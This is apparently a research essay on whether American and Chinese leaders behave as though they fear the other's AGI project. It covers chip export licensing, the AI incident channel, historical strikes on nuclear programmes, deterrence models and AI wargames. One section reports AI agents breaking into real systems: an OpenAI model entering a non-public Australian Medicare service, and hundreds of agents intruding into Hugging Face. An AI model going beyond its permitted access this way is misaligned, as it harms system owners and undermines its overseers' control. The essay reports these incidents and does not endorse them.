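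The Commerce Department also seems to have hurried to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). A *New York Times* investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, found an empty building at the company's address and corporate records linking its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*.

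Far fewer chips reached Chinese users than the department approved. The committee's records carry the label "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

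| Date | Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Requested (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Approved (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,000 |
| May 2026 | H200s delivered | None, according to Reuters |
| July 2026 | H200s in mainland China and Hong Kong | "Very small quantity" |
| November 2026 | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| November 2026 | H200s obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

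No total for deliveries is public. If Kessler's testimony and the Reuters figure of 600,000 are both right, most of the chips in Hong Kong arrived after mid-July. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, far below the H200's usual price. Either Nvidia had not counted most of them as sales in that quarter, or the Hong Kong estimate is too high. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why.

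The approvals are hard to reconcile with a belief that Chinese AGI would end American independence. A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion brings in $600 million. For a president who valued the country's independence at $100 trillion, that revenue alone would justify the sales only if they raised the chance of losing independence by less than 6 in a million. Trump had other reasons to allow the sales, including Nvidia's lobbying and the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but those are reasons for a leader who sees AI as a market.

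Withholding Blackwell chips from China is better evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead. But according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested to Fox News that Nvidia might sell them there in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He apparently expects the competition to continue through several generations of chips.

On 16 November the administration tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Companies based outside the United States now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue,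 because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. The rules followed a spying scandal at Nvidia rather than a Chinese advance towards AGI.

### Chinese refusals and mineral controls

Washington was willing to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping it. Chinese officials want companies to use domestic chips, although Bessent thinks these are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, Beijing has accepted slower progress now to become independent later. Chan argued that a government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would have imported as many H200s as it could.

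The refusal hurt China less than it seems, because Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries until November. Chinese officials may also have doubted that Washington would keep selling, and the November rules will have strengthened that doubt.

China could slow American AI by withholding minerals. It suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In September, the two governments were still working on American complaints about rare-earth shortages, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported. After the November chip rules, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Beijing needed to hold off on new rare-earth controls, which would wreck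 a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

Beijing has used minerals to bargain over chips and tariffs. If Xi thought American AGI would bring down the Party, he would have a strong reason to cut off mineral supplies to American chipmakers, even if that ended the trade truce.

### Public money and laboratory security

Congress has not funded the crash AGI programme that the USCC recommended, and private companies still pay for most American AI development. This is weak evidence of what American leaders believe, because a president who badly wanted to reach AGI first might leave the work to companies that already spend more than Congress would probably approve. China's government has a better reason to add public money, since by Graylin's figures the country spends far less on AI than the United States. Yet its five-year plan mentions AGI only briefly.

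Weak security is harder to explain this way. *Against racing to AGI* estimates that AI companies in 2025 could not have stopped the best state hackers. A company may not want to pay for that much protection, because the whole country would bear the loss if a rival stole a decisive technology. A government that expected such a loss would have good reason to pay for the protection or require it.

The White House instead chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described this as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. Its controls might help catch a spy, but a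 company that ignored them would face no penalty.

### No declared threats

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly threatened to attack the other's AI facilities. Proposals to do so, such as Stokes's and the MAIM paper's, come from outside government. The closest official language is the Chinese commerce ministry's promise, after the November rules, of countermeasures to defend China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests". The ministry was responding to trade restrictions and did not specify what it would do.

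### The AI dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September, four days before Xi visited the White House, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that China's commerce ministry later said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held the first dialogue on AI at that round of trade talks. At their summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents.

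The two governments have described the results differently. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares the two accounts. Bessent gave more detail in November, in a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) and in an interview after the Shenzhen summit.

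| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Discuss risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods | Absent from the public summary |
| Military use | Humans involved in any major military action | AI under human control, with no specific military limits |

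The military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the Shenzhen talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained what human involvement means. It could mean that a commander must confirm every strike, or only approve the operation as a whole.

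The incident channel is just as vague. Neither government has said who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should quickly be told about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared definitions, either side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

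The November exchange still had no announced date on the 17th. On 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned.

A working channel could lower the risk that a misunderstanding starts a war. It would not reassure a leader who feared that the rival's project would succeed, because neither government has agreed to limit its AI development or admit inspectors. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

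The decision to talk is poor evidence that either leader is unafraid. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions comparisons to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963, when each had good reason to see the other as a threat to its existence.

### When AI agents broke into real systems

Several governments had to respond in 2026 to AI agents that had broken into real computer systems. In the clearest case, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government publicly attributed the breach to an OpenAI agent, but there is no sign that it treated it as an attack by the United States.

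Politicians in Washington also focused on the company. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after nearly 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

These reactions show that a government can treat a serious intrusion by AI as a company's failure. But Australia is an American ally, OpenAI acknowledged what its model had done, and the known damage was small. The US government might react very differently if a Chinese laboratory's AI agent entered a Pentagon network and the laboratory denied it.

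Bessent has already blamed China for AI attacks in general, saying in his November interview that any such attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The Hugging Face break-in contradicts him, since American-built agents carried it out. Although he blamed China, he did not call for retaliation. His remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead and provide better defences.

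### Why conduct has been mild

The simplest explanation is that neither leader expects AGI soon or thinks it would decide much. If AI is mainly a large industry, it makes sense for Washington to license older chips and for Beijing to protect its own chipmakers. Trump told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He was weighing safety against profits and did not mention national survival.

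A president confident in the American lead would act in much the same way, because selling older chips would not seem to threaten that lead. This cannot explain China's restraint, since China is behind, but Chinese leaders may be confident of catching up. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe that it can.

Trade interests explain the timing of several decisions. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, reporters asked Trump how hard to press Beijing, and he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". At the summit he said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. But a president who thought the country's independence was at stake would be very unlikely to put farm exports first. Trade can therefore explain mild conduct toward China only if the president has little fear of Chinese AI or thinks the danger is far off.

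Either government could have secretly sabotaged the other's training runs or threatened it in private without this appearing in the public record. But a government trying to cripple Chinese AI would have little reason to license 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, though two of its departments might be working against each other. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rules after Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department.

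A Chinese official trying to predict Trump's behaviour would need to know which explanation is right. If disbelief or confidence restrains Trump, a convincing report of a Chinese breakthrough could end that restraint within days, and the chip sales of 2026 would be poor evidence of what he would do next. If he is more concerned about trade, he would have another reason to hesitate, because a war with China would destroy far more trade than any export rule.

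## History: when leaders attacked or spared a rival's nuclear programme

Several leaders have had to decide whether to attack a rival's unfinished nuclear programme that could change the balance of power. Some ordered an attack, while others who had equally alarming intelligence chose to accept a nuclear-armed rival.

### Attacks and near-attacks since 1941

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that did not yet have nuclear weapons. An attack or a serious plan was more likely if the two countries had fought before or had divergent foreign policy interests, or if the target was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred governments, which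 would accept substantial harm if they thought a nuclear-armed rival would be a serious threat.

According to a public record of the Fuhrmann and Kreps study, other researchers re-ran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict (2.845, with a standard error of 1.006). This confirms the calculation but not Fuhrmann and Kreps's judgement of which governments were serious about attacking.

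A wider survey by Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes many of the cases. The table shows a selection.

| Date | Government | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | Repeated raids delayed production |
| 1967 | Egypt | Dimona, Israel | Planned, not carried out |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Asked for American help and did not get it |
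| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Destroyed |
| 1982–87 | India | Kahuta, Pakistan | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off |
| 1984 onwards | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Repeated damage |
| 1991 | United States | Several sites in Iraq | Some destroyed, others missed |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Considered, then replaced by a deal |
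| 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Heavily damaged |

Many of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons, when the attacker had already taken on most of the risks and losses of fighting. The raids of 1981 and 2007 are closer to a peacetime attack on an AI project.

The near-attacks also suggest that fear of the consequences matters more than the statistical result implies. Fuhrmann writes that American officials spared China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. Such fears can stop a leader from carrying out an attack even when they don't stop the government from planning one. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the North Korean programme. A deal made an attack unnecessary,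 so nobody knows whether President Clinton would have ordered it.

### Kennedy and Johnson on China, 1961 to 1964

Two American presidents faced the Chinese nuclear programme in quick succession, which allows an unusually direct comparison. John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, his options included attacking nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. Lyndon Johnson became president in November 1963 and let the programme continue. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

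Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, attributes the difference to the presidents' beliefs about nuclear weapons. A 2018 Carnegie Endowment review of her article says she used archival evidence to show how Kennedy's settled pessimism about the spread of nuclear weapons led him to consider force. Johnson was more confident that the United States could manage nuclear-armed adversaries, which seems to have led him to rule out force just before the test. Georgia Tech reports that her later book extends the argument to three more presidents and several Israeli prime ministers.

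Both presidents believed the programme was real. By late September 1964, Johnson's secretary of state was publicly warning that a test might come soon. The presidents disagreed about what a bomb would allow Beijing to do. This was a disagreement about V in the opening inequality, and photographs of the test site could not resolve it.

The comparison is still imperfect because Johnson faced an election and a growing war in Vietnam, while Kennedy died eleven months before the test and so never had to choose between attacking and giving up. Whitlark's evidence therefore does more to explain why a president considers force than why he uses it. The review, also published by ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, notes a few anomalies in her account of Johnson. His advisers still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action against the Chinese programme in September 1964, which suggests that the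 administration had not completely ruled it out.

### Moscow on China, 1969

In 1969, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border that March, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. By then China had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs, though it had few ways to deliver them.

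Much less is known about what Leonid Brezhnev thought was at stake than about Kennedy's fears. He knew much about the targets, because Soviet engineers had helped to build China's nuclear programme before the two countries fell out. He could not have been sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and China might have used any that survived to destroy a Soviet city. Soviet talk of an attack may have been a bluff to make China negotiate. If so, it partly worked, since China agreed to border talks that autumn, though it kept its nuclear weapons.

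This is the closest precedent for the kind of threat that MAIM requires, because a great power appeared to threaten the strategic programme of a nuclear-armed rival. Agreeing to talks was a small concession for China, so the episode does not show that such a threat can make a country abandon a programme it considers vital.

### Begin on Osirak, 1981

After Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that "this country and this people would have been lost". He compared the danger to another Holocaust.

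Begin's certainty about Iraq's intentions went beyond the evidence. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had it under safeguards that should have made military use difficult. He also spoke after the raid, when he had to defend it.

Begin did not need to be certain of the danger to order the raid. Israel had to destroy only one reactor, and Iraq was already at war with Iran. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Suppose Begin put V at 100, thought the raid would remove half of the danger and expected to lose 2 by it. The raid would then be worthwhile at any q above 4 per cent. When a leader expects to lose little by attacking a single target, the attack is therefore weak evidence of how likely the leader thought the danger was.

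Scholars still dispute how much the raid achieved. Afterwards, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and when the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were.

Israel did not attack every nuclear programme in an unfriendly country. Algeria may also have wanted a bomb, but Fuhrmann thinks Israel left its facilities alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. In 2007 Ehud Olmert, then Israel's prime minister, asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush thought the US air force could do so easily, but he declined because he expected an attack without warning or public justification to cause "severe blowback". Olmert, whose country borders Syria, then ordered an Israeli strike.

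### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025. In his announcement, Netanyahu (2025) described a threat to Israel's "very survival" and said that Iran could produce a weapon within a year, or perhaps a few months. The United States joined the attack, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. When the fighting ended after 12 days, Netanyahu (2025) claimed in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* to have removed two threats of annihilation, from nuclear weapons and from ballistic missiles.

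Before the attack, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report, says the strikes lengthened this to between nine months and a year by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The agencies and the IAEA say Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts believe it secretly kept key parts of that work.

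Eight months later Trump went to war again, on a much larger scale. In his statement of 28 February, he said that the earlier strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme but that Iran had tried to rebuild it and could soon have missiles able to reach America (Arab News, *Read US President Trump’s statement on Iran in full*, 2026). *Trump projects war on Iran could last four to five weeks* (Navy Times, 2026) reports that many experts thought such missiles were years away and that Trump called the operation the "last best chance to strike".

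In an address a month into the war, which the White House summarised in *President Trump Delivers Powerful Primetime Address on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Trump called a nuclear-armed Iran an "intolerable threat". He expected it to lead to coercion, conquest and decades of economic pain. These are grave dangers to American troops, allies and interests, but they fall well short of the destruction of the United States. Netanyahu, by contrast, spoke of annihilation. A president can therefore go to war over a rival's weapons programme without believing that his own country's survival is at stake, at least if the rival cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Trump also had other aims, including destroying Iran's navy and missile industry, so the nuclear programme only partly explains the war.

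The new attacks did little further damage to the programme. After two months of war, American intelligence still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb. Most American strikes had hit conventional forces, Iran's leaders and its arms industry, and few major nuclear targets remained that aircraft could destroy easily and safely. Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and much of it was probably deep underground. American officials considered sending troops to seize the uranium.

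The estimate may understate the damage. Marco Rubio argued that Iran would now be less able to defend its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a bomb. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work, because practical experience can be lost when scientists die, even though bombing cannot destroy scientific knowledge.

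The costs were much clearer. Thirteen American service members died in the first month, and Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A truce in April and a memorandum of understanding in June did not settle the conflict, and by July the two countries were attacking each other again. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American analysts did not expect the strikes to soften Iran's negotiating position. As of 1 December, mediators were still trying to restart talks while the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026). CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* quotes Trump as saying he no longer needed an agreement.

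The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor, so any leader deciding whether to attack again will know less about it than Netanyahu and Trump did the first time. IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said that it could not verify where the highly enriched uranium was or rule out that Iran had diverted it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors got into the Bushehr power plant in September, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they had no access anywhere else. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and inspectors have never seen, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment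 plant, its report says* (2026).

### How uncertainty affects the choice

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses a formal model to explain why poor information about a programme can lead to war. In the model, a country decides whether to make a military investment that would quickly shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, the country does not invest, because it knows that doing so would bring a preventive war, and there is peace. If the country can hide the investment, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

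A simple example shows how much depends on detection. Suppose a finished weapon would be worth 100 to the country that builds it, the programme costs 10, and a preventive attack would cost the country 150 and destroy the programme. If the rival has a chance d of discovering the programme in time and always attacks when it does, the country can expect to gain

(1 − d) × 100 − d × 150 − 10.

This is positive only if d is below 0.36. A rival with more than a 36 per cent chance of finding out can therefore prevent the programme from starting, if its threat to attack is believable.

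The second model, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), follows a programme over time. One state tries to build a bomb while another imperfectly observes its progress. If they have no deal, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Waiting has option value because the programme's progress depends partly on luck. The watching state can be surprised by a completed bomb, or it can fight a "mistaken" war against a programme that was less advanced than it thought.

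In Bas and Coe's model, the danger of preventive war ends once a state has the bomb. The proof is in the online appendix to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. Suppose the new nuclear state's rival would now win a war with probability 0.4, and the new nuclear state would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is in dispute by fighting. The rival can keep half and offer the other half, which equals what the new nuclear state would expect from a war (0.6 less 0.1). Both accept because no further shift in power is coming.

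Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that in this model, better intelligence or sabotage can have unintended effects, and a policy that discourages one country from seeking a bomb may encourage another. One possible reason is that a government with good intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which gives a rival more time to work on a bomb before it has to fear a strike.

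Some cases fit these predictions better than others. Netanyahu's claim that Iran was months from a bomb fits Bas and Coe's prediction of an attack at the last moment. But Fuhrmann notes that neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was close to building a weapon. Israel seems to have attacked early because each programme depended on one reactor that was not yet running, and bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material. In 1964, Johnson expected a Chinese test soon and still did not attack. Even when a bomb is imminent, leaders have a reason to act only if they think stopping it is worth the consequences.

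Debs and Monteiro's argument fits the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 better. Saddam's government had obstructed inspectors for years, and the United States went to war over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The argument also helps explain Trump's decision to attack Iran in February 2026, since Iran was then further from a bomb than in June 2025, by American estimates, but much harder to observe. The first attack on Iran, in June 2025, fits less well, because inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost every day when it came. They could measure enrichment at declared plants, but they could not see whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, so the programme was never transparent in the model's sense.

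### What carries over to AI

After 1945, every leader knew that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, yet Kennedy and Johnson still disagreed about how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. Leaders considering AGI would also have to judge what the technology could do, so Whitlark's finding probably applies even more strongly to AI. A change of president could reverse American policy towards a Chinese project even if the project stayed the same. The same uncertainty may also make an attack less likely, because a leader who feared AGI would have no example like Hiroshima, which Begin could point to when he described what an Iraqi bomb would do.

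The finding that governments accept heavy retaliation does not carry over so easily to nuclear-armed great powers. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, and no attack in the record targeted a great power with a secure nuclear force. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the United States never carried them out. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 although Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons, but the missiles missed. Trump accepted a blocked strait and an energy crisis to attack Iran, but China could respond to an attack by destroying American cities.

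Fuhrmann and Kreps's other findings apply differently to the United States and China. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests still diverge, so each has some reason to fear the other's project, but only the Chinese project belongs to an autocracy. In Fuhrmann's survey, every country that suffered a strike before it had nuclear weapons was non-democratic. A Chinese attack on an American project would therefore have no close precedent, though Chinese leaders may find democracy less reassuring than Western governments do.

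History gives mixed support to Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Israel, however, has repeatedly attacked programmes that threatened its regional nuclear monopoly. It was much stronger in the air than its targets, and none of them could respond with nuclear weapons, unlike most rivals the United States might have attacked after 1949.

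An attacker would also have to hit more targets to stop an AI project than to stop most nuclear programmes. Iraq and Syria each had one essential reactor, while Iran had several important sites and stored its uranium underground. Mazarr expects hundreds of AI-related targets in each of the two countries. Large data centres are harder to hide than uranium, but model weights are much easier to copy and move, and researchers who survive an attack can start again. A single raid like the one on Osirak would therefore probably not stop a national AI effort.

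A short delay may matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. The June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months. If every attack did the same, a government would need ten of them to hold a rival back for five years. But the leading country in AI may be only months ahead, so a six-month delay might let the attacker finish first. That would make sabotage attractive to a leader who expected the first AGI to bring a lasting advantage.

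Most AI projects are also commercial, and the harm to customers, investors and allied companies would be a further reason not to attack them. But civilian purposes did not protect earlier targets. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and the Bushehr plant was meant to generate electricity. A commercial project is also harder to deter. In the detection example, the bomb programme cost 10, and a 36 per cent chance of discovery was enough to prevent it. If the work instead earned 40 from customers before any attack, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 56 per cent to prevent it. Companies would continue most of this work even if no government wanted it for military use.

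An attack on an AGI project is likely to cause a similar loss of information. Iran shut out inspectors after the strikes, and a country whose data centres had just been bombed would probably stop publishing research, restrict foreign staff and move its best models to more secure sites. The attacker could then be tempted to strike again because it no longer knew what its rival was doing, as Debs and Monteiro describe. Iran's response to two wars is already causing this kind of alarm. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, reports that Tehran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent while inspectors remain locked out.

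A nuclear test shows rivals that the time for a preventive attack has passed. The United States considered war with North Korea in 1994 but has not attacked it since its first nuclear test in 2006, as Bas and Coe's model predicts. Other governments may conclude that the safest course is to finish their nuclear programmes quickly. An AI project has no equivalent signal, so a rival could go on believing that an attack might still work, even after the new system had made attacking far more dangerous.

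## Games, simulations and surveys

Some players in strategy games have chosen to attack a rival's AGI project. Their decision was closer to the one national leaders would face than Kennedy's or Begin's was, but the players knew that nobody would die.

### Intelligence Rising

In 2017, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing what became Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race for advanced AI. They wanted to explore plausible futures and make people more aware of catastrophic risks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024.

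Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. In it, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects without knowing the other teams' choices. It can keep some of its moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice and partly by comparing the teams' military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research advances through four levels, and the top one, "radically transformative AI", includes AGI. When a team deploys such a system, another roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

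Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching the top level. They call these players "bad losers". The attackers were usually a government and a company from the same country, and either of the rival countries could attack. The paper's summary describes the attacks as military actions, but its example is a cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's project or steal the technology. Such an operation belongs on the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder and is weak evidence of willingness to go to war.

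Some games ended in war, fought with troops, autonomous weapons and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. But these wars were not always attempts to stop a rival's project. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly to take control of its chip factories.

The facilitators think the trailing side attacks because it fears domination. Without a treaty to protect its independence, it expects the winner to impose its own values permanently. The facilitators often saw such attacks even when the leading side had worked hard on safety, so fear of an accident cannot explain them all. The fear of a single winner was probably mistaken in some cases, because several teams often reached the top level on the same final turn.

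These experiences convinced the facilitators that an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states was critical to avoiding disaster. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement. But they don't know how to make the winner keep its word, the same problem that Patell and Guest study. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. The game may encourage this, because the facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply or defect.

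### Three facilitators' memories

The finding about bad losers comes from the recollections of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who each ran between 15 and 20 games. They had filled in a standard form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, their co-author Alexander Saeri, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator's forms back to him as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed recurring patterns on his own, and the three grouped their answers together.

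This procedure makes it harder for one person's opinion to dominate, but it does not produce a count, so "quite a few" could mean six games or 20. The facilitators had also compared notes for years, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They also acknowledge the problem that the same people designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper.

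The players were also unlike the people who would make the real decision. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement work on risks from AI. Most of the others were for students, academics, think tanks, training courses and companies. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so.

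Of the 35 games held in person, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the US government, but this may only reflect how people outside China imagine its government. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

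According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game validates growing alarm that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The game can show how such a race might unfold, but it is poor evidence that one will happen, because its designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises leave more of the important questions open. RAND says each one simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president on national security. Participants advise the president on how to respond, but they don't have to give the order themselves. Rich Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, describes the exercises as a way to get structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative. They let participants practice for a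 crisis and aren't meant to predict what a president would do.

The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has built a system that crosses the AGI threshold and asks for government support. By Graylin's figures, $200 billion is between two and a half and four times what China spends on AI in a year, but at most a fifth of what the United States spends. An American official who received the same report in late 2026 might therefore find it less frightening than the scenario's designers intended.

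Participants were free to reject either claim. Predd and colleagues report that the participants discussed whether the technical claims were true and argued about how exactly the United States would be in danger if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage. The participants had to decide for themselves how much was at stake, whereas the countries in Root's model have fixed payoffs that make mutual sabotage the dominant choice.

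Participants who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

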